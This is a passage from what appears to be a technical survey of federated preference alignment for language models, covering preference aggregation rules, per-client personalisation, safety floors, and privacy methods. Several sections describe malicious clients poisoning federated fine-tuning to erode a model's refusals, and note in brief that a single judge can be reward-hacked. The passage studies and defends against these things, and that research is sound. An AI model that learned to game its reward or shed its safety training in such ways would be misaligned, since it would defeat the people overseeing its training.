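| FedRLHF | generates and scores responses, and trains the assistant | the assistant's parameters or adapter, both ways | each client's changes to the assistant | heavy computing and a constant need for feedback |
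| FedBis | trains a judge, which can be small | the judge's adapter, both ways | a model of the clients' shared preferences | reward hacking of a single judge |
| FedBiscuit | trains one judge and regularly tests all of them | one adapter both ways, plus all judges at each regrouping | several judges, and how well each one fits each client | too little training per judge |
| Returning scores | scores the server's responses | responses to clients, numbers back | each client's opinion of each response | one combined reward may hide disagreements |
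| Par-S²ZPO | runs two versions of the model without backpropagation | one bit per parameter to clients, one bit back | whether each client preferred its change | people may not notice small changes |

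## Combining preferences when clients disagree

Federated DPO and FedBis both produce a single model that all clients share. When hospitals disagree, for example about whether summaries should use bullet points or full sentences, the training loss determines how much each hospital's preference influences the model.

### What pooled training does with opposed preferences

Suppose every client has compared the same two responses, X and Y, to the same instruction. Clients with a share $p$ of the total weight prefer X and the rest prefer Y. If $m$ is the DPO margin in favour of X, the pooled loss is

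$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m) - p$, so training settles where $\sigma(m) = p$, which gives

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 50:50 the margin is 0, and the model stays at its reference. At 60:40 the margin is 0.405, and at 90:10 it is 2.20.

A tie therefore favors the response that the reference model already produces more often. If the reference model produces X nine times as often as Y, the tuned model will too, even though half the clients prefer Y.

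A margin of 0.405 looks like a mild compromise, but the margin already includes the factor $\beta$. Training multiplies the odds of X over Y by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 60:40 split, this factor is about 58. If X and Y were equally likely at the start, the model gives the response preferred by a minority with 40% of the weight less than 2% of the time. Even a 51:49 split becomes about 60:40 at this $\beta$, and only $\beta = 1$ would preserve the original split. RLHF has the same problem because the Bradley-Terry reward model learns the same reward difference, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which the same $\beta$ then amplifies.

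The weights also determine which side counts as the majority. Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 preference pairs, and only the largest prefers bullet points to full sentences. Weighting by number of pairs makes $p$ 0.6, so bullet points win. With equal weights, $p$ is one third, the margin is −0.693 and full sentences win.

In practice, training usually stops before the margin converges. The instruction may also indicate which style the client wants. If each hospital adds "use bullet points" or "use full sentences" to its prompts, one model can learn both styles. This solution requires the fewest resources for differences that clients can put into words.

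In the earlier experiment with 40 simulated clients, opposing preferences were almost evenly balanced, and the shared reward model was right about half the time on average. However, Kim (2026) reports in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* that the model's accuracy was over 60% for the two groups that liked humour and under 40% for the two that didn't. The preferences had not cancelled exactly, and the slight imbalance was enough for the model to favour one side.

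### Letting each group score the answers

When clients send back parameters, the server can't determine which of them disagreed about what. If they return a score for each response instead, the server can compare the scores, and its operator can choose a rule for resolving disagreements.

To score responses automatically, each group needs a predictor of its own preferences. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used federated averaging to train one on the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, with each group of respondents as a client. The predictor is a small transformer that takes a few survey questions, along with the share of a group that chose each option, and predicts the shares for a new question. A group that took no part in training can still use it by supplying a few examples.

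On new groups, the federated predictor scored about 4% better than a centrally trained one and was about equally fair across groups. Srewa and colleagues report that it converged 46% faster, in 634 rounds compared with 1,180 centralised passes. But each round had six local passes, so the federated predictor made more than three times as many passes before converging.

*APPA*, by the same three researchers, uses this predictor to train an assistant. The server first fine-tunes a model on the most common answer to each survey question, then repeats these steps:

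1. The server's model answers each question with a probability for every option.
2. Each group uses the predictor, now frozen, and a few of its own examples to estimate how its members would answer.
3. The group scores the model's answer between 0 and 1 by how close it is to this estimate, and returns the score.
4. The server combines the groups' scores into one reward and updates the model with PPO.

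For questions with ordered options, APPA uses the Wasserstein score to measure how closely a model's answers match a group's. Suppose the options are "agree", "unsure" and "disagree". The group's estimated shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model's probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50%. To match the group, the model would have to move 30% of the probability by two steps, a distance of 0.6. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 2, gives 0.3, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.7. For unordered options, APPA uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions.

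The prompt asks for the preferences of "a typical group" and doesn't name one, so a single answer has to serve every group.

### Mean, minimum, maximum and the rules between them

The simplest rules for step 4 take the mean, the minimum or the maximum of the groups' scores. Park and colleagues proposed a family of rules in 2024 that includes all three. For $N$ groups with scores $r_i$, the combined reward is

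$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

This is close to the minimum when $\alpha$ is large and negative, becomes the mean as $\alpha$ approaches 0, and is close to the maximum when $\alpha$ is large and positive. The table applies four rules to three possible answers, with each rule's winner in bold.

| | Scores from groups 1, 2 and 3 | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | $\alpha = -5$ |
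|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | **0.767** | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.727** |
| Answer B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.700 | **0.7** | 0.7 | 0.700 |
| Answer C | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.550 |

Using the mean selects the answer with the highest total, even though group 3 does badly. This works well when groups differ only slightly, but a group with unusual views loses out whenever the other groups' combined gain exceeds its loss.

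Taking the minimum favors whichever group is worst off. It would mean giving up any gain for groups 1 and 2 to avoid a small loss for group 3. A group can then dominate training if its scores are low for other reasons, such as a poor predictor, or if it deliberately reports low scores.

Taking the maximum favors whichever group already likes an answer most. This is hard to defend as a rule for sharing a model, although it does little harm if the groups mostly agree.

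A moderately negative $\alpha$ gives extra weight to low scores without ignoring the rest. With $\alpha = -5$, answer A still has the higher reward, but with $\alpha = -10$ its reward falls to 0.693, below answer B's. Choosing $\alpha$ requires a judgement about fairness, because the data don't determine the right value.

All these rules count groups equally, whatever their size. Splitting one country into five regions would give its people five scores instead of one, so how groups are defined determines how much influence people have.

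### How APPA adjusts its weights

APPA replaces the single $\alpha$ with a separate weight for each group, which grows when the model has served that group badly. The server keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's scores, made up of 80% of the old value and 20% of the latest average score. Group $g$'s weight is

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ is 0.1. If three groups have past scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the exponents are 1, 2 and 4. The exponentials are 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84.

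The server then computes the reward as

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right)$$

If the current scores are also 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the third group has about 89% of the influence on the next update, so the rule behaves almost like the minimum. As the third group's scores improve, its weight falls. If two groups' past scores differ by 0.02, one weight is only 1.2 times the other, and the rule is close to the mean.

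APPA also switches to the plain mean when the scores are nearly equal. It measures this with a fairness index, which averages

$$\frac{1}{1+(\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean})^2}$$

over the questions. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have a standard deviation of 0.125 and a mean of 0.767, which gives 0.974. The switch happens at 0.99.

### Results on GlobalQA and OpinionQA

*APPA* tests the rules on two sets of survey questions. GlobalQA has 2,554 questions and uses countries as the groups, while OpinionQA uses groups of Americans, such as Protestants, men or people in the South. The table shows the average score over groups on the probability task, then the worst group's score.

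| | Mean rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| GlobalQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| GlobalQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| OpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| OpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

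APPA has the highest average and the highest worst-group score in all five rows except Qwen3-0.6B on OpinionQA, where the minimum rule reached an average of 0.823 and APPA only 0.780. According to the paper, such a small model responds too weakly to the reward for the adaptive weights to steer it.

It isn't clear that the adaptive weights caused APPA's lead on GlobalQA. With Gemma, the worst-served country ended only 0.018 below the average, so its weight would have been about 1.2 times that of an average country. Weights this close to equal shouldn't beat the mean rule by 0.03 for the worst country. Under the mean rule, Qwen also ended slightly below the 0.730 it scored before reinforcement learning, so that run seems to have failed altogether. The results have no error bars, and differences between runs may explain part of the gap. On OpinionQA, the worst group started about 0.12 below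 the average, so the weights had much more to correct. APPA beat the mean rule there by just under 0.02 for the worst group.

On GlobalQA, the mean rule's fairness index was exactly 0.0300 lower than the minimum rule's for all three models, which is surprising for separate training runs.

*APPA* reports improving the worst group's result by up to 28%. This figure matches the second task, in which Gemma ranked the options for GlobalQA and the worst country scored 0.359 under the mean rule and 0.461 under APPA. The original Gemma model scored 0.434, but fine-tuning on majority answers reduced this to 0.329, so most of the later gain recovered what fine-tuning had lost.

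The results for ranking on OpinionQA were less favourable to APPA. The minimum rule did better than APPA for the worst group with Llama (0.294 compared with 0.285) and Qwen (0.237 compared with 0.230), although APPA had better averages. With Gemma, the mean rule had the best average, and no rule improved on the fine-tuned model's worst-group score of 0.318.

### An earlier test that included the maximum

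Only an earlier study, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), includes the maximum rule. It compared all three simple rules with a first version of the adaptive one, using Gemma-2-2B and the GlobalQA questions. As expected, when training used the Wasserstein distance, the maximum rule had the lowest average distance (0.03, compared with 0.05 for the others) but the largest distance for the worst-served country (0.07, compared with 0.06). When training used a different measure, however, the maximum rule had the lowest Wasserstein distance both on average and for the worst-served country.

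One likely reason is that countries' answers are fairly similar, so a model that suits one also suits many others. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that this dataset may make agreement relatively easy. Another possible reason is that their formula defines the score as a distance, with 0 for a perfect match, so it is unclear whether the maximum picked the best-served country or the worst-served.

The first adaptive rule switched to the mean at a fairness index of 0.9. The index for the Wasserstein distance was already 0.98 before reinforcement learning, so the rule probably used the mean throughout those runs, which would explain why its results were almost identical to the mean's. *APPA* fixes this with a higher threshold.

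### Limits of the survey experiments

Both studies use multiple-choice questions, and the model answers with only a line of numbers or letters. A model could accurately predict how Nigerians and Germans answer a question about the EU and still write a one-sided essay on the same topic. Scoring a discharge summary would require a predictor that can interpret summaries, and PluralLLM was trained only to predict survey answers.

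The targets are also estimates. Each country answered only some of the questions, so PluralLLM fills the gaps, and its predictions serve as the correct answers in both training and testing. If it wrongly predicts that a small group agrees with its neighbours, training rewards the model for repeating the mistake and testing counts the mistake as correct. Such errors are probably most common for groups with little data, the same groups the fairness rules should help. A better test would compare the final model with survey answers that the predictor never saw.

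### Balancing objectives inside one model

A client's own preferences can also conflict. Most people want an assistant that is both helpful and harmless, but improving one can reduce the other. *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki et al., 2025) resolves this conflict at each client and still produces a single shared model.

Every client has one reward model per objective and calculates a separate gradient $g_j$ for each. The server could combine them all, but with two objectives each client would have to send twice as much data. In FIRM, the client combines its own gradients using weights $\lambda_j$ that add up to 1 and minimise

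$$\Big\|\sum_j \lambda_j g_j\Big\|^2 + \beta\,\|\lambda\|^2$$

The first term finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. A small step in this direction improves every objective, unless the average is zero. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (1, 0) and the harmlessness gradient is (0, 2). Without the second term, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined step (0.8, 0.4) improves both objectives at the same rate.

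The second term, whose $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO, keeps the weights stable. Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients point the same way, with lengths 1.0 and 1.1 at one hospital and, because of random noise, 1.1 and 1.0 at another. Without the second term, the first hospital puts all its weight on helpfulness and the second puts all its weight on harmlessness. Over many steps their models would drift apart, even if the hospitals have the same preferences. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45 at the first hospital and the reverse at the second. Nourzad and colleagues report that the term made training smoother and improved the trade-off between objectives.

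A variant of FIRM lets the developer favour one objective by reducing its penalty. Nourzad and colleagues also prove that a simplified form of FIRM approaches a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change improves every objective. This is a weak guarantee about values, because a model that refuses almost everything could be at such a point. FIRM doesn't settle disagreements between clients, since it averages their models in the usual way. If one hospital wants more caution than another, both get the same compromise.

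### A private adapter for each client

Clients can instead have different models. The simplest way is for each client to fine-tune a copy of the shared model, as described earlier for specialist tasks and personal reward models.

Kim found that pooling the data gave personal reward models a worse starting point than federated training. When preferences were opposed, starting from the pooled model was worse than starting from a randomly initialised one. Pooled batches mix contradictory examples, while in federated training each client learns from consistent examples before the server averages the models. The federated model's advantage generally grew as local training increased from 1 to 30 steps per round. This is unusual because long local training normally increases drift, but here the aim was a model that clients could adapt quickly.

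*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* makes the private part permanent in a method called pFedDPO. Each round works as follows.

1. The server sends the shared base model.
2. The client adds its private adapter and trains both together with the DPO loss.
3. It sends back only the change to the base model and keeps the adapter.
4. The server averages the changes.

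In the 50:50 example, the shared margin can stay at 0 while the adapters raise it for half the clients and lower it for the other half. The heterogeneity term in pFedDPO's convergence bound can be smaller than the one for federated DPO, because the adapters account for some of the differences between clients. However, the bound also has an extra error term for adapters that haven't finished training, and the heterogeneity term may not be smaller if the clients' adapters change the model in unrelated ways.

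The evidence for pFedDPO is limited. In the small DistilGPT-2 test mentioned earlier, average accuracy reached about 80% after 80 rounds, with individual clients between 75% and 85%. But this was accuracy on the training pairs, and ordinary federated DPO did about as well. The clearest benefit was a smaller gradient, which doesn't show that any client got better answers. Differences between the clients' gradients fell by 85% to 90%, but the paper notes that some of this drop reflects general training progress.

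pFedDPO also sends changes to the whole base model, so it loses the main advantage of adapters. FedPDPO, the method of Zhu and colleagues, does the reverse. As the pFedDPO paper describes it, clients share an adapter but keep a private output layer and a private reward layer. The upload stays small, and average accuracy rose by up to 4.8%. For hospitals with large models, this is the more practical design.

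### One model that adapts to preference types

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* describes FedVPA-GP, which keeps one assistant but gives it a short description of each client in the form of 32 numbers. A small network infers these numbers from the difference between the responses the client chose and those it rejected.

1. The clients train a judge together, as in FedBis, but the judge's choice also depends on the client's 32 numbers.
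2. The server uses the judge to label pairs of the assistant's own responses for each kind of client.
3. It trains the assistant on these pairs with DPO, with the 32 numbers as an extra input.

With little data per client, the numbers describing each client can become almost identical, so personalisation has no effect. To counter this, FedVPA-GP has each client use other clients' descriptions as a first guess and learn which ones are relevant. The server also sorts clients into two equal groups by their descriptions, and training pulls each group towards a different reference point. The descriptions add only 256 bytes to each client's upload, and a round takes 18% longer than with federated DPO.

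In the main experiment, half the clients had only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half had only comparisons about harmlessness. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4o preferred the trained Gemma-2B's responses to a fixed baseline's. FedVPL is the method without the two countermeasures.

| | 10 clients: helpful | harmless | 100 clients: helpful | harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
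| Federated DPO | 52 | 83 | 41 | 75 |
| FedBiscuit | 52 | 82 | 43 | 76 |
| FedVPL | 67 | 89 | 53 | 80 |
| FedVPA-GP | 73 | 96 | 60 | 92 |

The gains are much larger than the reported variation of 1 to 3 points, and they also hold for a minority group. With Qwen-2 0.5B and only two of ten clients in the helpfulness group, FedVPA-GP won 65% of comparisons on helpfulness and FedBiscuit won 44%. In a separate test, the network inferred descriptions of clients that had taken no part in training from those clients' own data. They got nearly the same quality as the clients that had taken part, with 63% for helpfulness compared with 65%.

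However, these clients contradict each other less directly than those in the 50:50 example, because a client with only helpfulness comparisons has expressed no preference about harmful requests. The number of groups was set to two because the data had two known types. Real clients may not fall into neat types, and nobody would know the right number of groups in advance.

### Adapting from 20 examples

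A new client may have very few preference pairs. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) proposes Approximate Pareto Optimality (APO), which prepares shared starting points that clients can adapt quickly. APO trains an aligner, a lightweight add-on that adjusts a language model's responses.

Each client gives every objective a weight. APO then optimizes toward the point where weight times loss is the same for all objectives. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a helpfulness loss of 0.2 and a safety loss of 0.8 would qualify, because both products are 0.16.

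APO groups clients first by which objectives are furthest from their targets, then by how much each objective needs to change. Each group trains a shared aligner, and a second phase trains it to adapt from small samples in a few steps. A new client picks the closest group's aligner and adapts it with 20 examples.

Yang and colleagues tested this on preferences from Chatbot Arena users, with helpfulness and safety as the objectives, and on UltraFeedback, with helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. A reward model scored the responses using each client's own weights.

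| | Best rival method | APO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Chatbot Arena, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.67 |

APO scored highest in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and group. Its elaborate method of grouping clients contributed little, since simply grouping them by their weights averaged 0.70 on UltraFeedback with Llama, compared with 0.72 for APO's method. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a shared starting point and preparing it for adaptation.

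FIRM balances objectives the same way for every client, while APO lets each client choose its own balance. APO's approach is fairer to clients with unusual needs, but it also lets a client give safety almost no weight.

### Whether clients can opt out of safety

Yang and colleagues illustrate conflicts between clients using the example of a client that gives almost all its weight to one objective. If a client sets helpfulness to 0.99 and safety to 0.01, APO's target allows the safety loss to be 99 times the helpfulness loss. That larger safety loss would barely lower the client's score, because the test uses the client's own weights.

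Clients can also make their models less safe by accident. A hospital whose preference data only compares summaries has no examples of refusals, so its private adapter may gradually undo what the shared model learned about refusing. The FedVPA-GP paper warns that extreme personalisation could reinforce harmful biases and calls for safety guardrails, but doesn't specify any. Srewa and colleagues also describe the balance between openness to different values and ethical limits as largely unaddressed.

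The objection is serious, but it doesn't show that one shared model is safer. If 60% of the weight favours complying with a harmful request, pooled DPO pushes the model towards compliance for everyone, including clients who wanted a refusal. Some departures from the common standard are also legitimate. A poisons unit, for example, needs answers about toxic doses that a public chatbot might reasonably withhold.

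A sensible compromise is to personalise style, detail and subject matter above a common floor of safety. A federation could try to build this floor in several ways:

- Set a lower limit on the safety weight. In APO, a limit of 0.3 with two objectives would reduce the allowed ratio of losses from 99 to about 2.3. But this limits only a ratio, so a model that is bad at both objectives would still meet it.
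- Give every client the same set of refusal pairs and mix them into all private training. This mainly prevents accidental loss.
- Require every personalised model to pass the same test, with a minimum refusal rate for harmful requests and a maximum for harmless ones. This measures behaviour directly and is the strongest of the three.

Who can run such a test depends on the method.

| | What differs between clients | Who can test the final model |
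|---|---|---|
| APPA, FIRM | nothing | the server |
| FedVPA-GP | a description of 32 numbers | the server, for a range of descriptions |
| FedPDPO | private output and reward layers | each client |
| pFedDPO | a private adapter | each client |
| APO | an adapted aligner | each client |

With a private adapter, the server has to trust the client's report. A client that holds the whole model can also fine-tune away the model's refusals outside the federation, so no training rule will stop a determined client. A contract between hospitals could require an independent check of each final model, but a million phone users couldn't realistically agree to such a contract. For them, it is safer to keep the assistant on a server that controls which descriptions it accepts.

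The clients would also have to agree on the floor, and they may not. Averaging their views would let a majority lower the standard for everyone, while the minimum rule would give the strictest client a veto. A veto may be acceptable for a short list of serious harms, but if the list grows, the poisons unit's assistant will stop answering its questions.

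## Protecting the model from harmful data and clients from data leaks

Agreeing on a minimum standard of safety doesn't help if training on some clients' data makes the model fall short of it. The server can't search the clients' text for harmful examples because it never receives that text. Yet the updates clients send and the finished model can still reveal parts of it. The remedies for these two problems partly conflict, because some checks for harmful training require the individual updates that privacy methods hide.

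Unsafe examples from a minority of clients, whether careless or malicious, can undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Harmless data from a specialised field can also weaken refusals, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing safety after fine-tuning. Even hospitals that trust one another completely should therefore test refusals after each run.

### Filtering examples on the client's device

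*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with careless clients, whose unfiltered chat logs may contain threats or dangerous instructions. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, could find many of these examples but is too large for a phone. FedDetox trains a filter with 25 million parameters to imitate it.

1. The server trains the filter on about 14,000 prompts, using both their correct labels and the large classifier's probabilities, and sends it to every client.
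2. Each client runs its own prompts through the filter and flags those that are probably unsafe.
3. The client turns every flagged example into a preference pair. A standard refusal becomes the preferred response, and the original response becomes the dispreferred one.
4. The client trains with DPO and uploads its adapter as usual.

In the main test, ten clients trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 rounds, with two taking part in each round. About 40% of their 16,000 prompts were harmful. All figures are percentages.

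| | Starting model | No filter | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful AdvBench requests that succeeded | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 7.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.7 | 53.5 | 55.4 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 46.9 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

FedDetox restored most of the lost safety, and the model still refused fewer harmless prompts than the starting model. But it recovered less than half of the loss on TruthfulQA, where training on harmless data alone scored 45.8%, so the conclusion that FedDetox doesn't compromise general usefulness is too strong.

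When clients discarded flagged examples without adding refusals, 25.6% of harmful requests still succeeded, so most of the benefit came from the added refusals. Zhu, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a public set of refusals would work as well without the filter.

They also don't report how often the filter is wrong, which matters most when harmful examples are rare. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 examples are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 harmful examples and about 50 harmless ones. Each harmless example it flags would teach the model to refuse a legitimate question, perhaps one about an overdose. Because the filter reads only the prompt, it could also replace a careful answer to an alarming question with a refusal. A malicious client can also choose not to run the filter.

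### Recognising harmful training from the returned adapter

The server can also examine what clients send back. Older defences such as Krum compare the clients' updates and remove or downweight those that look unusual. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) found in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* that six such methods helped very little. Their explanation is that learning to answer harmful requests changes a model in much the same way as learning to answer ordinary ones, since both teach it to respond directly and in detail.

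Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Safe-FedLLM* by training a classifier on labelled examples of harmless and harmful updates. The two findings are compatible, because a trained classifier can detect differences too small to stand out in a general comparison.

The classifier, called a probe, uses the change in the first layer's $B$ matrices since the start of local training. It scales this change to length 1, giving a list of numbers $\tilde{x}$, and computes the probability that the update is harmful:

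$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c)$$

The weights $a$ and the constant $c$ come from training before the federation starts. The server multiplies each client's usual weight by a safety factor between 0 and 1. If three clients have 500 examples each and safety factors of 1, 1 and 0.01, their shares of the average are about 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.5%. If the average safety factor is below 0.2, the server skips the round. Without this rule, three harmful clients with factors of 0.01 would each get a third of the weight.

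Safe-FedLLM has three versions. The step version checks the adapter after each local training step, and the client version checks only the final adapter. Both become less reliable as the shared model changes, so their safety factors stay fixed after round 20. In the shadow version, each client trains a second adapter only for checking. This adapter never enters the shared model, which keeps the probe reliable in later rounds.

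Tao and colleagues simulated ten clients with 500 conversations each. Three of the clients had harmful data. In each of 100 rounds, three of the ten clients took part. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a judge model rated safe, followed by a helpfulness score out of 10.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful clients | 75.8 / 2.72 | 96.2 / 5.14 |
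| Harmful clients, plain averaging | 14.8 / 3.18 | 44.2 / 5.15 |
| Safest older defence | 20.6 / 2.96 | 67.1 / 4.58 |
| Step version | 76.4 / 3.07 | 58.5 / 5.04 |
| Client version | 66.0 / 3.05 | 56.7 / 5.14 |
| Shadow version | 77.1 / 3.20 | 96.9 / 5.17 |

The shadow version restored safety completely on both models without reducing helpfulness. With Qwen, however, the step and client versions did worse than the best older defence. Across the tests with Llama, they also wrongly flagged 2.5% to 18.3% of harmless updates, while the shadow version wrongly flagged at most 0.6%.

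The second adapter raised the memory each client needs from 20.6 to 41.2 GB, too much for a 24 GB graphics card. The probe also works poorly with a different base model, and clients must start from the same random adapter used in the probe's training.

The low error rates may not carry over to real federations. Tao and colleagues trained and tested the probe on data from the same sources, although they excluded overlapping examples. Data from an honest but unusual client, such as a poisons unit, might look more suspicious than the general conversations in these experiments.

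### Safety training after aggregation

The server can also repair the combined model and leave the clients' updates alone. Ye, Chai and colleagues propose a defence in which the server prepares harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. After the last round, it fine-tunes the shared adapter on 1,000 of these examples for 500 steps. The examples can come from an existing dataset, a separate language model or the shared model itself.

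The test used Llama2-7B and again had three harmful clients out of ten. The ordinary clients' data came from one of two collections of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat and WildChat. The scores mean the same as in the previous table, but the models and the helpfulness judge differ.

| | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful clients | 66.2 / 4.19 | 43.3 / 4.75 |
| Harmful clients, no repair | 26.0 / 4.14 | 12.3 / 4.54 |
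| Repair with an existing dataset | 44.2 / 4.11 | 17.5 / 4.85 |
| Repair with a separate model's examples | 84.2 / 4.23 | 82.1 / 4.33 |
| Repair with the shared model's own examples | 72.9 / 3.73 | 57.7 / 4.39 |

Repairing the shared model with examples from a separate model made it safer than it would have been without any harmful clients. The repair also worked with 100 clients, raising the safety score from 9.4% to 82.1%. It excludes no clients, so it can't wrongly exclude an honest one. The loss in helpfulness ranged from zero to about 0.4 points. However, these tests, like OpenFedLLM's, could have missed over-refusal.

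Repair may also not last. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning services, notes that a provider may not know which examples caused the damage or whether someone will fine-tune the model again. In a federation, a preference stage or a private adapter added after the repair could weaken refusals again. An alternative is to strengthen the model before any client trains it. The Vaccine method does this by disturbing the model's internal signals during safety training, so that later fine-tuning shifts them less.

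### How updates and finished models reveal data

Updates can reveal training data because they are computed from it. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) shows that when a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix, the gradient from one example is the input multiplied by an error signal. If the input is (3, 0, 1) and the error signal is 0.5, the gradient is (1.5, 0, 0.5), which has the same proportions as the input. A real update mixes many examples and training steps, so recovering text from it is harder but sometimes possible.

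A finished model can also reproduce its training text. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) measured this with clinical records and other data. Full fine-tuning across clients led to high rates of memorisation, and LoRA reduced them by up to a factor of 10 with almost no loss of accuracy. The reduction was large for Llama 2 7B but smaller for a Mistral model of the same size. Even the tuned models that memorised least scored about ten times higher on memorisation than untuned ones. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) also found that LoRA reduces memorisation, though not in a specifically federated setup. LoRA adapters are therefore a good start, but they don't guarantee that a patient's details stay out of the model's answers.

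Preference data add another risk, because the label reveals somebody's judgement even if neither response is confidential. Suppose two responses take opposite sides on abortion and an employee marks one as better. At the start of DPO, swapping the label exactly reverses the update from that pair. Anyone who knows both responses and receives this update could work out which one the employee chose. This is much harder when one update combines hundreds of pairs.

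### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without receiving any individual update in readable form. Clients commonly do this by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the sum.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add up their values, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Each pair secretly agrees on a mask, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. The masks are 7 for A and B, −3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C.

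| | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | + 7 − 3 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.5 | − 7 + 5 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.4 | + 3 − 5 | −1.6 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The server gets the correct sum but cannot learn anything useful about each hospital from the three numbers it receives. Real systems choose masks from a very large range and have a procedure for removing the masks of clients that drop out. For a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples before masking the result.

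*SHE-LoRA* uses encryption for a similar purpose. Clients encrypt selected parts of their adapters with a scheme that lets the server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

Secure aggregation hides each client's update but reveals the sum. In a federation of three, two clients that share their updates with each other can subtract them from the sum to find the third's, so the method offers limited protection. It also doesn't stop the finished model from reproducing its training text.

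Secure aggregation also restricts how the server can combine adapters. Plain averaging and RoLoRA work with it because they need only sums. FLoRA has to stack each client's matrices, and FedLEASE has to compare them to form groups, so neither works with secure aggregation in its usual form.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the result of training. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

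$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including a patient's note can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, such as one in 100,000.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain note was in the training data. For each value of $\varepsilon$, the table shows how confident the attacker can become after seeing the result, ignoring $\delta$.

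| | Attacker's initial belief: 1% | Attacker's initial belief: 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | at most 2.7% | at most 73% |
| $\varepsilon = 3$ | at most 17% | at most 95% |
| $\varepsilon = 6$ | at most 80% | at most 99.8% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | at most 99.6% | at most 99.995% |

These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker would usually learn less. But a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 10$ promises very little.

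The usual training procedure has two extra steps. The client first shortens each example's gradient $g_j$ to a maximum length $C$, which is called clipping. It then adds random noise to the sum over the batch:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{g_j}{\max(1, \|g_j\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. With $C = 1$, clipping scales a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). Clipping limits each example's effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

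A stated $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only together with three details.

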